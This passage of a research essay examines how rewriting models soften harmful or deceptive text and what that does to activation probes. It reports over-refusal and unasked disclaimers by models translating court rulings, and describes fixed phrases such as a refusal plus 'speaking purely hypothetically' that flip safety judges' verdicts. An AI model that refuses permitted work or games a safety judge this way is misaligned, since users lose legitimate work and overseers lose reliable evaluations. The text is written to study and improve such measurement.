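But an overlap with refusal doesn't prove contamination. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) studied steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy and openness in six models. The two texts in each pair differed only in the letter of a multiple-choice answer, so differences in disclaimers can't have caused an overlap. Even so, some vectors pointed partly along the refusal direction and others partly against it.

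In five of the six models, the steering vectors' overlap with the refusal direction strongly predicted how steering changed the model's resistance to one type of attack. When Li and colleagues removed the refusal component from the vectors, the safety side effects typically shrank by 15 to 25%. The overlap therefore causes some of the side effects, but a single refusal direction leaves most of them unexplained.

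The additive model also gives different results when u and v overlap. If their cosine similarity is 0.5, the 25 rewrites with refusal style turn the measured direction by only 15 degrees. But better rewrites can't remove the effect of disclaimers, because even the perfect direction v gives a harmless text with a disclaimer half the score of a harmful text without one.

Two directions can have a low cosine similarity and still do much the same thing. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) built refusal vectors for two models by three different methods. The vectors' cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42, but the circuits they acted through (the internal connections that carried the effect) overlapped by about 90%. A new direction could therefore have a low cosine similarity with an older refusal direction and still trigger refusals.

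### When a bad probe passes

The opposite error, false robustness, can arise when the same rewriter supplies both the pairs and the test. Imagine a heavy-handed rewriter that reduces every harmful text to an intensity of 0.2 and adds a disclaimer, while leaving the harmless texts as they are. The computed direction is

d = 0.2v + u

which lies 79 degrees from v and mostly tracks disclaimers. The table compares this direction with the perfect one, again with u and v at right angles and two standard deviations long. Each AUROC measures how well a probe separates the harmful texts from ordinary harmless ones.

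| Direction | Harmful texts reworded by the same rewriter | Original harmful texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2v + u | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| v | 0.61 | 0.92 |

A researcher who tests only on rewrites would keep the disclaimer probe and discard the perfect one. Testing on more styles, such as formal letters or casual posts, doesn't expose the mistake as long as the rewriter adds disclaimers each time. The result even looks like unusually strong evidence that the direction captures meaning, because the probe works in every style the researcher asked for.

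Changing the rewriter may not help. If the second model also adds disclaimers, they could push activations the same way even if they are worded differently, as the common core of features that Joad and colleagues found suggests. A rewriter that weakens the harm but adds no disclaimers would lower the score, but the researcher might attribute the drop to the new rewriter's style.

If steering with a measured direction makes a model refuse, that alone doesn't show whether the direction came from harmful content or from the rewriter's warnings. Adding a direction that came from the warnings would tend to make the model refuse or moralize. A real harmfulness direction could also make it refuse, because a safety-tuned model has learned to refuse when it detects harm.

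### An honesty direction that failed on reworded questions

False brittleness doesn't explain every probe that fails on paraphrases. Zolfaghari tested probes on questions from TruthfulQA, a public collection about things that people often get wrong. The probes distinguished "honest" from "dishonest" versions of a model almost perfectly on the original questions, but scored only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends heavily on how the questions are phrased.

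Sanitization is a poor explanation here because the paraphrasing changed the questions, most of which were harmless. The contrast between honest and dishonest lay in the answers and in which version of the model processed them. Toning down a question about a popular myth doesn't make the dishonest version honest, so c would stay the same in the additive model. Sanitization would be a more plausible explanation if a language model had reworded the false answers, since Mishra and colleagues found that a rewriter may quietly correct them.

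The drop is also too large for weakened rewrites to explain. By the formula for wrong labels, an AUROC can fall from 1 to between 0.52 and 0.59 only if 81 to 95% of the dishonest examples lose the concept completely. If every example weakened equally, the concept's intensity would have to fall to 7% or less of its original value. Even for hate speech, the highest refusal rate Im and colleagues measured on English texts was about 32%.

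All three kinds of paraphrase scored similarly, which is also evidence against sanitization as the cause of the drop. If sanitization had caused it, word swaps would probably have lowered scores less than full restructuring, because they leave less room to tone the text down.

Zolfaghari's own explanation is also hard to reconcile with another result. The same kind of probe, trained only on TruthfulQA, scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on MMLU, a set of exam questions on subjects such as biology, philosophy and mathematics. Those questions differ from the TruthfulQA questions far more than a paraphrase does, so a direction that depended on TruthfulQA's phrasing should have failed on them too.

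A change in the models might account for both results. Zolfaghari fine-tuned them with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leaves the original weights unchanged. The adapters in the paraphrase test may have had different settings from those in the main experiment, which Zolfaghari attributes to the loss of the original computing environment. Fine-tuning strongly affects activations whatever the training data contain. In a control experiment, a probe distinguished between two adapters trained on random data, unrelated to honesty, with an AUROC of about 0.99 to 1.00. If the honesty probe had partly learned to recognize the original adapters, replacing them would have lowered its score even without paraphrasing.

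Some evidence counts against this. The direction that separated the two control adapters hardly overlapped with the honesty direction (their average cosine similarity was below 0.05). But that control direction came from one pair of adapters, and another pair might produce a different one. Removing the control direction also increased the honesty probe's log-loss, a measure of error that takes confidence into account, by 4 to 23%.

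The inputs may have differed too. Before any fine-tuning, probes already separated correct from incorrect examples with AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.84. The model was the same for both groups at that point, so the separation must have come from the text, most likely the answers. Zolfaghari describes the paraphrase test as using activations for the reworded questions. If the answers weren't included after those questions, the test lacked part of the original contrast.

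Zolfaghari could distinguish these explanations from a real effect of paraphrasing by running the later adapters on the original wording of the same 106 questions, with the inputs in the same format. The published results give scores only for the three kinds of paraphrase. If the original wording also scored around 0.55, paraphrasing would not explain the low scores. A score near 1 would mean that small changes in wording made the probe fail, and would make its success on the exam questions much harder to explain.

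## How to detect that the concept has been lost

When a probe scores badly on reworded texts, the probe or the rewrites may be at fault, and a researcher can only find out which by examining the texts. The checks range from a search for "I'm sorry", which takes almost no effort, to ratings by trained people who don't know which texts a model rewrote. Quick checks can cover a whole dataset, while slower ones are usually limited to a sample.

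### Phrase searches, word counts and similarity scores

A search for phrases such as "I can't help with" finds plain refusals but misses softening and substitution. It also wrongly flags a faithful rewrite in which a character apologizes.

Fixed lists of phrases are also brittle. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested automatic judges that label a model's reply as safe or unsafe. The simplest judge, which only looked for refusal phrases, had correctly labeled 287 refusals as safe. When the researchers put "Here is the information you asked for." in front of them, it labeled all 287 unsafe. Yet putting an apology in front of a harmful reply never made it label the reply safe. A plain search for "I'm sorry" can't explain both results, so the judge probably followed a somewhat different rule from the published one.

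Word counts can reveal added disclaimers, and are most useful when compared between the two halves of the contrastive pairs. If the deceptive texts grew by 20 words on average and the honest ones by two, the rewriter has probably added something to only the deceptive half. Hollinsworth and colleagues guarded against such differences when they built FIBS. They grouped transcripts by the number of messages and the length of the final reply, then removed some from the more common label until the share of deceptive transcripts in each group was within 0.06 of the overall share. This keeps length from predicting the label, but it can't restore a lie that the rewriter removed. Word counts can also miss softening, because it may barely change the length. The original roof story has 17 words and the softened version has 18.

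A high similarity score doesn't show that the concept survived, as the examples from Quebec's statutes showed. A low score is more informative because it helps identify refusals and off-topic rewrites. An extremely high score suggests that the rewriter returned the text almost unchanged. Casula and colleagues dropped paraphrases that scored above 75 out of 100 on a measure of matching characters, along with outputs in the wrong format. This left between 94 and 97% of the paraphrases, and 26% of those still carried the label "hateful", the same share as in the original data. Human annotators found that many of the paraphrases with that label were no longer hateful.

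### A classifier trained on the originals

A classifier can check whether each rewrite still seems to belong to its original category. Casula and colleagues trained one on the original posts and discarded every paraphrase that it labeled differently from the original post. This cut the share of hateful examples from 26% to 2% for Llama's paraphrases, 3% for Mixtral's and 4% for Mistral's. These rounded figures imply that the filter kept only about 5 to 12% of the paraphrases of hateful posts, but almost all of the paraphrases of harmless ones.

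Some of the discarded paraphrases were benign, but the classifier may have rejected others that were still hateful because they lacked familiar words. It had been trained on posts whose most typical hateful words were slurs and swear words, which had largely disappeared from the paraphrases. Casula and colleagues suggest that the classifier overfitted the original data and misjudged texts that differed too much from it.

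Their later experiments support this suggestion. They trained new hate speech classifiers on the paraphrases, with and without the filter, and tested them on HateCheck, a set of examples designed to expose weaknesses in such classifiers. The score averages performance on hateful and harmless texts, and 1 is perfect.

| Training data | Score on HateCheck |
|---|---|
| Original posts | 0.39 |
| Paraphrases after the filter | 0.35 to 0.37 |
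| Paraphrases without the filter | 0.60 to 0.67 |

If the filter had removed only harmless text with the wrong label, keeping that text should not have helped this much. The shortage of hateful examples in the filtered data probably doesn't explain its low score, because the original posts had plenty and led to a similarly low score. Training on benign text labeled "hateful" may also have made the classifiers more likely to flag any text, which could raise the score if they had been missing a lot of hate. The results therefore suggest that the filter removed some hateful paraphrases, but they don't show how many. Casula and colleagues could find out by running the filter on the 3,000 paraphrases that people labeled and counting how many of the hateful ones it rejects.

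This kind of filter has a particular disadvantage for activation research, where the researcher wants rewrites that vary the vocabulary. The hateful rewrites that pass the filter are likely to be those that kept the original words.

### Comparing intensity before and after

Labels such as "hateful" and "deceptive" are too coarse to show partial softening. A better method is to rate both the original and the rewrite on the same ordinal scale, which is a set of levels in order. For deceit, the levels could be:

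1. No deception.
2. A misleading answer that contains nothing false.
3. A hedged lie, such as "It probably passed inspection."
4. A flat lie.

The researcher then computes Δ_c, the average change in level for each starting level c, as Ferrara and colleagues did for offensive language. If a text has several paraphrases, each counts equally in the average.

The ratings in the following table are invented. They describe 200 originals, each with one rewrite.

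| Original's level | Rewrite at 1 | Rewrite at 2 | Rewrite at 3 | Rewrite at 4 | Mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (40 texts) | 36 | 3 | 1 | 0 | +0.13 |
| 2 (40 texts) | 8 | 28 | 4 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 3 (60 texts) | 9 | 15 | 33 | 3 | −0.50 |
| 4 (60 texts) | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | −1.00 |

Of the 60 flat lies, 18 dropped one level, 12 dropped two and 6 dropped three. The total drop is 18 + 24 + 18 = 60 levels, an average of one level per text.

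The average shift across all 200 texts is only −0.45. Ferrara and colleagues treat any shift smaller than 0.5 as negligible, so a researcher who applied their rule to this average would miss the damage to the flat lies. Even within one level, a mean shift of −1 could mean that every flat lie became a hedged one, or that a third of them became completely honest. In the table, 18 of the 60 flat lies ended at level 1 or 2, where they are no longer lies.

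Some of this movement may be noise in the ratings, which Bowker's test allows for by comparing opposite movements. For levels 2 and 4 in the table, the squared difference between the two counts, divided by their sum, is (0 − 12)² / (0 + 12) = 12. The other five pairs work the same way:

| Pair of levels | Texts moving up | Texts moving down | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 8 | 2.3 |
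| 1 and 3 | 1 | 9 | 6.4 |
| 1 and 4 | 0 | 6 | 6.0 |
| 2 and 3 | 4 | 15 | 6.4 |
| 2 and 4 | 0 | 12 | 12.0 |
| 3 and 4 | 3 | 18 | 10.7 |

The total is 43.8. Four levels form six pairs, so the researcher compares the total with a chi-squared distribution with six degrees of freedom. If upward and downward moves were equally likely, the total would exceed 12.6 in 5% of trials and reach 43.8 in fewer than one in ten million.

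A large total shows that the movement between levels is lopsided, but it doesn't measure how much movement there was. With thousands of texts, even slight softening will produce a large total. The test also assumes that the pairs are independent, and three paraphrases of the same sentence violate that assumption. Ferrara and colleagues avoided this by giving their annotators only one randomly chosen paraphrase of each sentence. The chi-squared comparison becomes unreliable when few texts move between two levels, but the researcher can merge neighboring levels. With only two levels, Bowker's test becomes McNemar's test, and Zhou and colleagues used the exact form of that test for safe and unsafe verdicts.

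### Language models as raters

The paired method works with any rater, but its results depend on how accurate the ratings are. Ferrara and colleagues had six open models sort the same sentences into the same four categories as their experts. They left out GPT-4o mini because it had written the paraphrases and might have rated its own work too favorably.

| Rater | Accuracy against the experts | Mean shift for taboo sentences |
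|---|---|---|
| Experts | – | −1.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.52 | −1.34 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.45 | −2.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 | −2.33 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.42 | −0.70 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.42 | −0.60 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.35 | −0.90 |

OLMo, Qwen and Phi often put the original and the paraphrase in the same category, so they detected about half of the softening that the experts did, or less. Llama and Ministral overestimated it, but both were very poor at recognizing taboo sentences, so their figures mean little. Each model's shift is also measured from its own labels for the originals, so the rows of the table describe different sets of sentences.

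The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models. The experts worked from written guidelines that defined each category and gave examples, while the models' prompt contained only the category names. The models are also small and old by the standards of 2026. A stronger model with a detailed rubric would probably do better.

Ferrara and colleagues also trained six traditional classifiers on the experts' labels. The most accurate, a small neural network using word counts, labeled only 55% of held-out sentences correctly, but its mean shift for taboo sentences was −1.67, almost the same as the experts'. Because wrong labels can cancel out in an average, a rater like this might estimate how much a whole dataset has softened, but it is too inaccurate to decide which rewrites to keep.

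A graded score for each type of deception can capture more detail. Luikham had GPT-4.1 Mini score replies from 0 to 100 for fabrication and, separately, for omission. One person scored 120 of the replies using the same rubric. When scores of 50 or more counted as deceptive, the person and the model agreed on 85% of the 120 replies for fabrication and 82% for omission, but they agreed much less often on the exact score. A judge of this quality would probably detect that a lie had disappeared, but might not detect a drop from 90 to 60.

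In these disagreements, the judge tended to treat fabrication and omission as mutually exclusive, so it often gave a low omission score to a reply that replaced the true story with a false one. It also penalized replies for omitting facts the user didn't need. To catch substitution, a researcher could score deceit and hostility separately. The roof seller who says "Buy it or stop wasting my time" should score low on deceit and high on hostility. Asking about each concept in a separate request might stop the judge from trading one off against the other.

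Harmful instructions need a different scale. Gaebler and colleagues scored replies to harmful requests from 1 (declines the request) to 5 (fully satisfies it). In their rubric, they instruct the judge not to lower the score because of a disclaimer.

### Judges that react to apologies and disclaimers

That instruction addresses a weakness that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant measured in eleven models in *Safer or Luckier?* (2025). They showed each judge two copies of the same reply, one beginning "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this." The judge had to pick the safer copy or declare a tie, and a tie was the correct answer. GPT-4 Turbo picked the apologetic copy more often than the other by 97 percentage points. The figure was 83 for GPT-4o and 67 for Claude 3 Haiku. Command R Plus was almost unaffected, at −2, while the smaller Command R preferred the copy without the apology, at −49.

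The effect was smaller when the judges compared replies from two different models. Adding an apology then changed a model's win rate by at most 15 points, presumably because the judges also had real differences between the replies to consider.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that judges that agreed more often with people weren't necessarily less sensitive to such additions. Judges are usually validated by their agreement with human labels, but if most of the safe replies in the validation data contain an apology, a judge that only looks for apologies will agree with those labels. A majority vote of three judges with opposing biases reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

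All eleven judges date from 2024 or earlier. Zhou and colleagues found that some later judges are much more robust. They added fixed sentences to 300 harmful replies without otherwise changing them, so any change of verdict from unsafe to safe was a mistake. The most effective addition was a refusal followed by "speaking purely hypothetically". It changed 19.9% of GPT-4o mini's correct verdicts. When that judge scored each unaltered text three times, its verdicts were inconsistent on only 0.5% of the texts. The same addition changed 8.3% of verdicts from Llama Guard 4, a model built for content moderation, but only 0.4% from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.3% from gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, another moderation model.

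Ordinary disclaimers mattered less. A disclaimer at the start changed at most 2.8% of any judge's verdicts, and a moralizing comment at the end never made a judge more lenient. Partial refusals that add a reminder after the text may therefore cause little trouble, at least for these judges.

GPT-4o mini's original prompt already warned that a reply could begin with a refusal and still be unsafe. Zhou and colleagues replaced it with a shorter prompt that said to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing and grade only the harmful content, and the error rate fell from 19.9% to 1.7%. With the original prompt, the refusal changed 46% of GPT-4o mini's verdicts on disinformation but none of its 17 verdicts on malware. Zhou and colleagues suggest that judges are less reliable on prose than on code, which matters for datasets of lies because they are mostly prose.

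A judge that reacts to disclaimers will mistake a faithful rewrite with an added apology for a softened one. Researchers can avoid this by removing apologies and disclaimers before the judge sees the text. They can also easily test a judge in advance by adding a disclaimer to a hundred originals. If the scores change more than they do when the judge rescores the unchanged originals, the judge is reacting to the disclaimer.

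### The label audit of the FIBS dataset

Hollinsworth and colleagues generated 455,899 transcripts and used language models as judges to filter out those with doubtful labels. Filtering left 208,145 transcripts, and balancing the dataset reduced it to 163,016. In one part of the dataset, an assistant reports the result of a tool either faithfully or falsely. Pairs from that part had to pass a panel of three judges, only one of which was given the intended label.

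To estimate how many wrong labels remained, the researchers drew new random samples from each of the dataset's 28 families. They asked Claude Fable 5 whether the final reply in each transcript asserted anything false. Based on its answers, they estimated that 0.74% of the labels were wrong, with a 95% interval of 0.57% to 0.99%.

This figure measures disagreement with another model rather than actual error, so the audit can't reveal mistakes that Fable 5 and the filtering judges share. The rubric also follows the FIBS definition in counting a misleading but technically true reply as truthful, so a study of deception in general would need a different audit. Fable 5's safety filters flagged some of the texts, and the researchers used another model, GLM-5.3, to judge those. Safety measures can therefore interfere with judging as well as rewriting, probably on the most harmful examples.

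The low error rate required discarding more than half of the transcripts. A researcher who filters rewrites this heavily should check what kinds of text the filter removed, since the judges may reject subtle lies more often than blatant ones.

### Blind ratings by people

Blind human rating is the strongest of these checks because people can apply the definition of the concept directly, without learning it from labels or word patterns. Mixing originals with rewrites keeps raters' expectations about machine-written text from influencing the scores. Ferrara and colleagues gave each of ten annotators 500 sentences, which included both members of each pair, without showing which sentences were paired. Annotators could also answer "Difficult to say", which is useful when a sentence lacks the context needed to judge it.

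The blinding is imperfect. In a separate test, Casula and colleagues gave two experienced annotators 500 posts, 125 real ones and 375 paraphrases by language models. The annotators told the two apart with 88% accuracy, compared with the 75% they would have reached by calling every post machine-written. They often recognized paraphrases by their convoluted phrasing and unusually polite words. A rater who recognizes a paraphrase may expect it to be mild and score it accordingly.

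Human raters are also slow and expensive, so most projects will have them rate a sample and use a judge for the rest. The human ratings then show how often the judge is wrong on this material.

### Why the probe must not choose the rewrites

When the aim is to test a probe, using that same probe to filter the rewrites guarantees a good result. A low score on a supposedly harmful rewrite may mean that the rewriter softened it, but it may also mean that the probe failed to detect the harm, and leaving out low-scoring rewrites removes those failures from the test.

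Suppose a probe can't tell harmful rewrites from harmless ones. Its scores for both follow the same bell curve, so its AUROC is 0.5. The researcher then drops every harmful rewrite that scores below the average. The remaining harmful rewrites all score higher than the half of the harmless rewrites that are below the average, and they score higher than the other half 50% of the time. This raises the AUROC to 0.75. If the researcher also drops every harmless rewrite that scores above the average, the AUROC rises to 1, although the probe still can't tell the two kinds of text apart.

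A filter can have a similar effect without using the probe's scores. A second probe trained on the same activations will tend to make the same mistakes, as will a classifier trained on the same original texts. To avoid this, researchers should use only the text to decide which rewrites to keep, following rules set before they compute any scores.

The same goes for rewrites used to compute a new direction. If researchers select them with an older direction, the new one will tend to resemble it, and the resemblance will look like confirmation.

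Low scores can still help a researcher find texts worth reading. The person who reads them should not know the scores, and should also see a random sample of high-scoring texts. A researcher who checks only low-scoring texts will find the softened texts that lowered the result but miss the ones that raised it.

### Two controls

A check that finds no softening may be unable to detect it. Researchers can test this by mixing in texts that someone softened on purpose, most of which the check should flag. To produce these texts, they can start with the prompt that Gaebler and colleagues used to make answers vaguer, milder, more implicit or more descriptive, though some models may refuse to follow it, as GPT-OSS 20B did. Researchers should also include rewrites that a person has confirmed as faithful, to measure how often the check raises a false alarm.

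These two rates make it possible to correct the check's overall result:

true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

For example, suppose a judge flags 60% of the deliberately softened texts and 5% of the faithful ones. If it flags 16% of the ordinary rewrites, the estimated share of softened rewrites is (16 − 5) / (60 − 5), or 20%. This assumes that deliberate softening is about as easy to spot as accidental softening. The prompt for deliberate softening asks for changes throughout the text, so it will often produce more obvious cases than a rewriter that adds a single "probably". The control set should include small edits like that too.

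The second control uses a harmless concept to measure how much a rewriter weakens text in general. A researcher could collect descriptions of storms, rate their violence on a scale with the same number of levels, and have the same model rewrite the descriptions. If the most violent storms drop by 0.3 levels and flat lies drop by 1, as in the invented table, then general weakening may account for about 0.3 levels of the drop in flat lies.

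A lie is easier to break by accident than a description of a storm, because it depends on several parts of a text. White lies are a closer comparison because they have the same structure as harmful ones. In a story about a surprise party, for example, a friend who has booked the restaurant tells the guest of honor that nobody has planned anything. If the rewriter preserves this lie but softens the roof seller's, its training against harm is a likely cause. If it damages both equally often, it is probably bad at preserving lies in general, and clearer instructions or another model might help.

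### How many rewrites to check

If a researcher checks 59 randomly chosen rewrites and finds no failures, the failure rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. The reasoning is that if 5% of all rewrites had failed, the chance of drawing 59 good ones in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. To establish a limit p when there are no failures, the sample needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

which is roughly 3 / p. A limit of 1% takes 299 rewrites. Finding failures raises the number, and a sample with one failure must contain at least 93 rewrites to support the 5% limit.

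The sample has to come from the texts at risk. If half of a dataset is harmless, a random 59 will include only about 30 harmful texts, and 30 successes only show that the failure rate among harmful texts is below about 10%. It is better to draw 59 from the harmful half, and another 59 for each rewriter or type of harm the researcher wants to make a separate claim about. Making many claims at once requires larger samples, since one may pass by luck. Hollinsworth and colleagues allowed for 29 tests in their audit, and by that standard a family with no errors would need 125 texts instead of 59.

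The calculation also assumes that the rater notices every failure. If raters catch only 60% of failures, 59 apparent successes put the limit at 5% / 0.6, or about 8%.

Whether a 5% limit is strict enough depends on the purpose. If 5% of the harmful rewrites had lost the concept completely, the AUROC of the perfect probe in the earlier example would fall only from 0.92 to 0.90. That hardly affects a test of robustness, but comparing two probes whose scores differ by 0.01 would require a much stricter limit.

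## Whether base and less restricted models rewrite more faithfully

A researcher whose rewriter softens harmful text could switch to a model with less safety tuning. This helps only if safety tuning causes the softening, the replacement doesn't soften text for some other reason, and it writes well enough for the job. The evidence on all three is incomplete, and the best replacement depends on what causes the softening.

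### How safety training could teach a model to soften

Training a model to choose between answering and refusing would explain refusals, but not fluent rewrites that lack the harm. A newer kind of training rewards the middle ground. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain the method that OpenAI used for GPT-5, called safe-completion training, which judges the model's output instead of the user's apparent intent. In the reinforcement learning stage, where a model produces answers and high-scoring ones become more likely, each answer to a safety-related prompt receives the reward

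r = h × s

Here h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. Output that fully complies with OpenAI's content policy has s = 1, a severe violation has s = 0, and minor violations fall in between. An answer can be helpful by doing what the user asked, offering a safe alternative, or refusing with a good explanation.

The scores below are invented, and show what this reward could do to a request to reword a hateful post.

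| Output | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful rewrite | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Explained refusal | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Softened rewrite | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

The softened rewrite gets the highest reward, so a model could learn to weaken hateful posts even if nobody intended it to.

The same formula predicts that a model should rewrite the roof story faithfully. OpenAI's policy on wrongdoing targets output that gives a wrongdoer meaningful help, and a two-sentence story about a dishonest seller gives none. A faithful rewrite would score 1 on both scales and earn a higher reward than a softened one. If this reward causes the softening, models should soften hateful posts and dangerous instructions much more than fictional lies. They might still soften fiction too, where Yi and colleagues found that models play villains less convincingly than heroes.

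In a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI also trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. One learned to refuse, and the other learned to give safe completions. When the safe-completion version produced something unsafe, the content was usually less severe. Human reviewers, who saw only prompts about illicit behavior, rated a third fewer of its responses as clearly unsafe. A change in safety training can therefore make a model's output milder. But the experiment tested answers to users' prompts, not rewriting, and both versions had safety tuning, so it can't show how much harmful content a rewriter without safety tuning would keep. Kwon and colleagues describe a growing body of research, not limited to OpenAI, on training models to offer explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals.

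### Models also change harmless text

Another possibility is that language models alter whatever they rewrite, and harmful content is lost along with much other content. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. An expert had commented on each first draft, and the student had then revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave these first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. Some prompts asked for a general revision, others for minimal edits or grammar corrections only.

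The researchers converted every draft into an embedding and plotted how far it moved. The students' revisions moved the essays slightly and in various directions. The models' revisions moved them further and in a common direction, even when the prompt asked only for minimal edits or grammar corrections. Under the minimal-edit prompt, the models used 40 to 87% more adjectives and 31 to 56% fewer pronouns.

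Some edits reversed the argument. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars do not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Claude Haiku, asked to correct only the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits and deleted "perhaps". A model that makes such errors could turn the roof seller's lie into a true statement even if it had no tendency to avoid writing lies.

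The emotional tone of the essays shifted even more when the models worked without the expert comments, so the content changes those comments asked for probably don't explain the shift.

More recent models behave similarly. Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories under three prompts. On each of 13 measures of style, all three models shifted the stories in the same direction. The rewrites had longer words and more varied vocabulary, but fewer contractions and first-person pronouns. This happened whether the prompt said "improve" or "rewrite". Asking the models to preserve the author's voice made the changes 32% smaller but didn't change their direction.

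That instruction was better at stopping the models from adding things than from removing things. If the same is true of harmful text, telling a rewriter to keep the tone may prevent some disclaimers but be less likely to stop it from removing a slur or the sentence about what the seller knew.

The two studies disagree about whether the changes affect meaning. Van Nuenen found average similarities of 0.84 to 0.90 between originals and rewrites and concluded that the content had survived. Abdulhai and colleagues used the same embedding model for one of their analyses and concluded that the meaning had shifted. Embedding similarity can't determine which conclusion is right, as the edited Quebec statutes showed. The single example about self-driving cars is better evidence, though limited.

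Ordinary drift also differs from softening. When making general revisions, the models Abdulhai and colleagues tested used 37 to 54% more positive words, but also 24 to 38% more negative ones. A drift toward formal prose could explain why a slur becomes "individual", but it explains less well why a threat becomes less severe.

Earlier results on hate speech are consistent with a general drift. Mistral released its instruction-tuned models without moderation mechanisms, yet Casula and colleagues found that these models' paraphrases changed label about as often as those of the more cautious Llama-2 Chat. This is only weak evidence against safety tuning as the cause, because a model can learn caution from ordinary instruction data.

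Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the drift could come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to write what people rate highly. They didn't test this. If they are right, a helpful-only model that went through the same training would still drift, but a base model wouldn't. If training against harm is the main cause, either model would drift less.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

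The most informative comparison would use one model before and after safety tuning, on harmful texts and on harmless texts with the same structure. For lies, the harmless texts could be white lies, such as the friend's denial that anyone has planned a party. Raters would score every original and rewrite on the four-level scale for deceit. The effect of safety tuning on harmful lies in particular is then

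E = (H_after − H_before) − (W_after − W_before)

where H is the average change in level for harmful lies and W the average change for white lies. These figures are invented:

| | Before safety tuning | After safety tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful lies | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| White lies | −0.3 | −0.4 |

E is −0.6 − (−0.1) = −0.5. After safety tuning, harmful lies lose a full level. Of that loss, 0.4 was present before the tuning, 0.1 comes from a change that affects all lies, and 0.5 is specific to harmful ones. Switching to the earlier model would therefore remove a bit more than half of the loss.

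Most developers release only a base model and a finished one, which differ in much more than safety. The developers of OLMo-3, an open model, also release copies from the stages in between. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) uses these copies to study activation directions for four character traits, including "evil". The researchers computed each direction in the base model and measured how strongly it could steer later versions. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, weakened only the effect of the "impolite" direction. The effect of the "evil" direction fell at the next stage, direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the better of two answers.

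Those results concern steering, not rewriting, but they suggest which model versions to compare. The versions from before and after preference optimization both follow instructions, so the same rewriting prompt would work for each. Preference optimization teaches more than harm avoidance, and the white lies control for its other effects only if those effects are the same for both kinds of lie.

*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing test. It had models translate and summarize 100 passages from Swiss criminal rulings, most of them about sexual offenses. It also tested a version of Llama 3.3 70B altered to suppress refusals. The original model refused 6.8% of requests and added a disclaimer to 7.9% of its outputs. The altered version refused none but still added disclaimers to 5.1% of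 its outputs.

Wuhrmann and colleagues also had language models judge sanitization, but their scores were too inconsistent to use. The test therefore shows that suppressing refusals leaves many of the disclaimers in place, but not whether it reduces softening.

### Kinds of less restricted model

"Less restricted" covers models with quite different training.

| Kind of model | What its training leaves out | Who can use it |
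|---|---|---|
| Base model | Instruction following, preference training and safety tuning | Anyone, if the developer releases it |
| Helpful-only model | Training against harm | Mostly the developer's own staff |
| Lightly tuned open-weight model | Most safety tuning | Anyone with suitable hardware |
| Model with suppressed refusals | Nothing, since someone altered it after training | Anyone with suitable hardware |

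A base model has no safety tuning, but its pretraining data may have a similar effect. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a method for converting harmful web text into dialogues in which an assistant politely refuses a request and explains why. A base model trained on such dialogues might continue a harmful passage with a refusal.

If a developer leaves dangerous material out of pretraining, the model may lack the relevant concepts. A rewriter that has never learned how an attack works can't identify which details make a description of it dangerous, so it may drop or garble them even if it has no tendency to avoid the subject.

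Helpful-only models follow instructions and have no training against harm, so they would seem ideal for rewriting. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic used one to write training data for filters that block dangerous requests and answers. The model wrote questions on permitted and forbidden subjects, then harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers used language models to translate and paraphrase the data to make it more varied, much as an activation researcher would.

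Sharma and colleagues had another model remove inadvertent refusals from this data, which suggests that the helpful-only model still refused sometimes. They do not report how many refusals there were, or whether the paraphrases were as harmful as the originals. Outside researchers can't download such a model and would need an agreement with its developer to use one.

Lightly tuned open-weight models are easier to get. *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training safety filters, used Mistral 7B, which complied with so many harmful requests that the data contained too few refusals. It therefore added 5,200 examples of refusing or redirecting, written by Gemma 2 27B, a more cautious model. A model can also be permissive about one subject and not another. In *ToxiLab* (Hui, Guo and colleagues, 2025), Llama 2 13B produced usable political attacks at least 85% of the time but usable hate speech at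 most 10%.

Some commercial models have weak safeguards by design. Wuhrmann and colleagues needed each of their court passages in four languages, but most mainstream models refused to translate some of them, so the team used Grok-4.3 instead. If Grok toned down a passage, the benchmark contains the toned-down version.

### Whether the harm survives

Open-weight models that have been altered so they no longer refuse provide the most direct evidence on rewriting. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) had uncensored models rewrite 200 posts from the forum 4chan, all of which OpenAI's moderation classifier had flagged as harmful. The classifier also flagged 184 (92%) of the rewrites.

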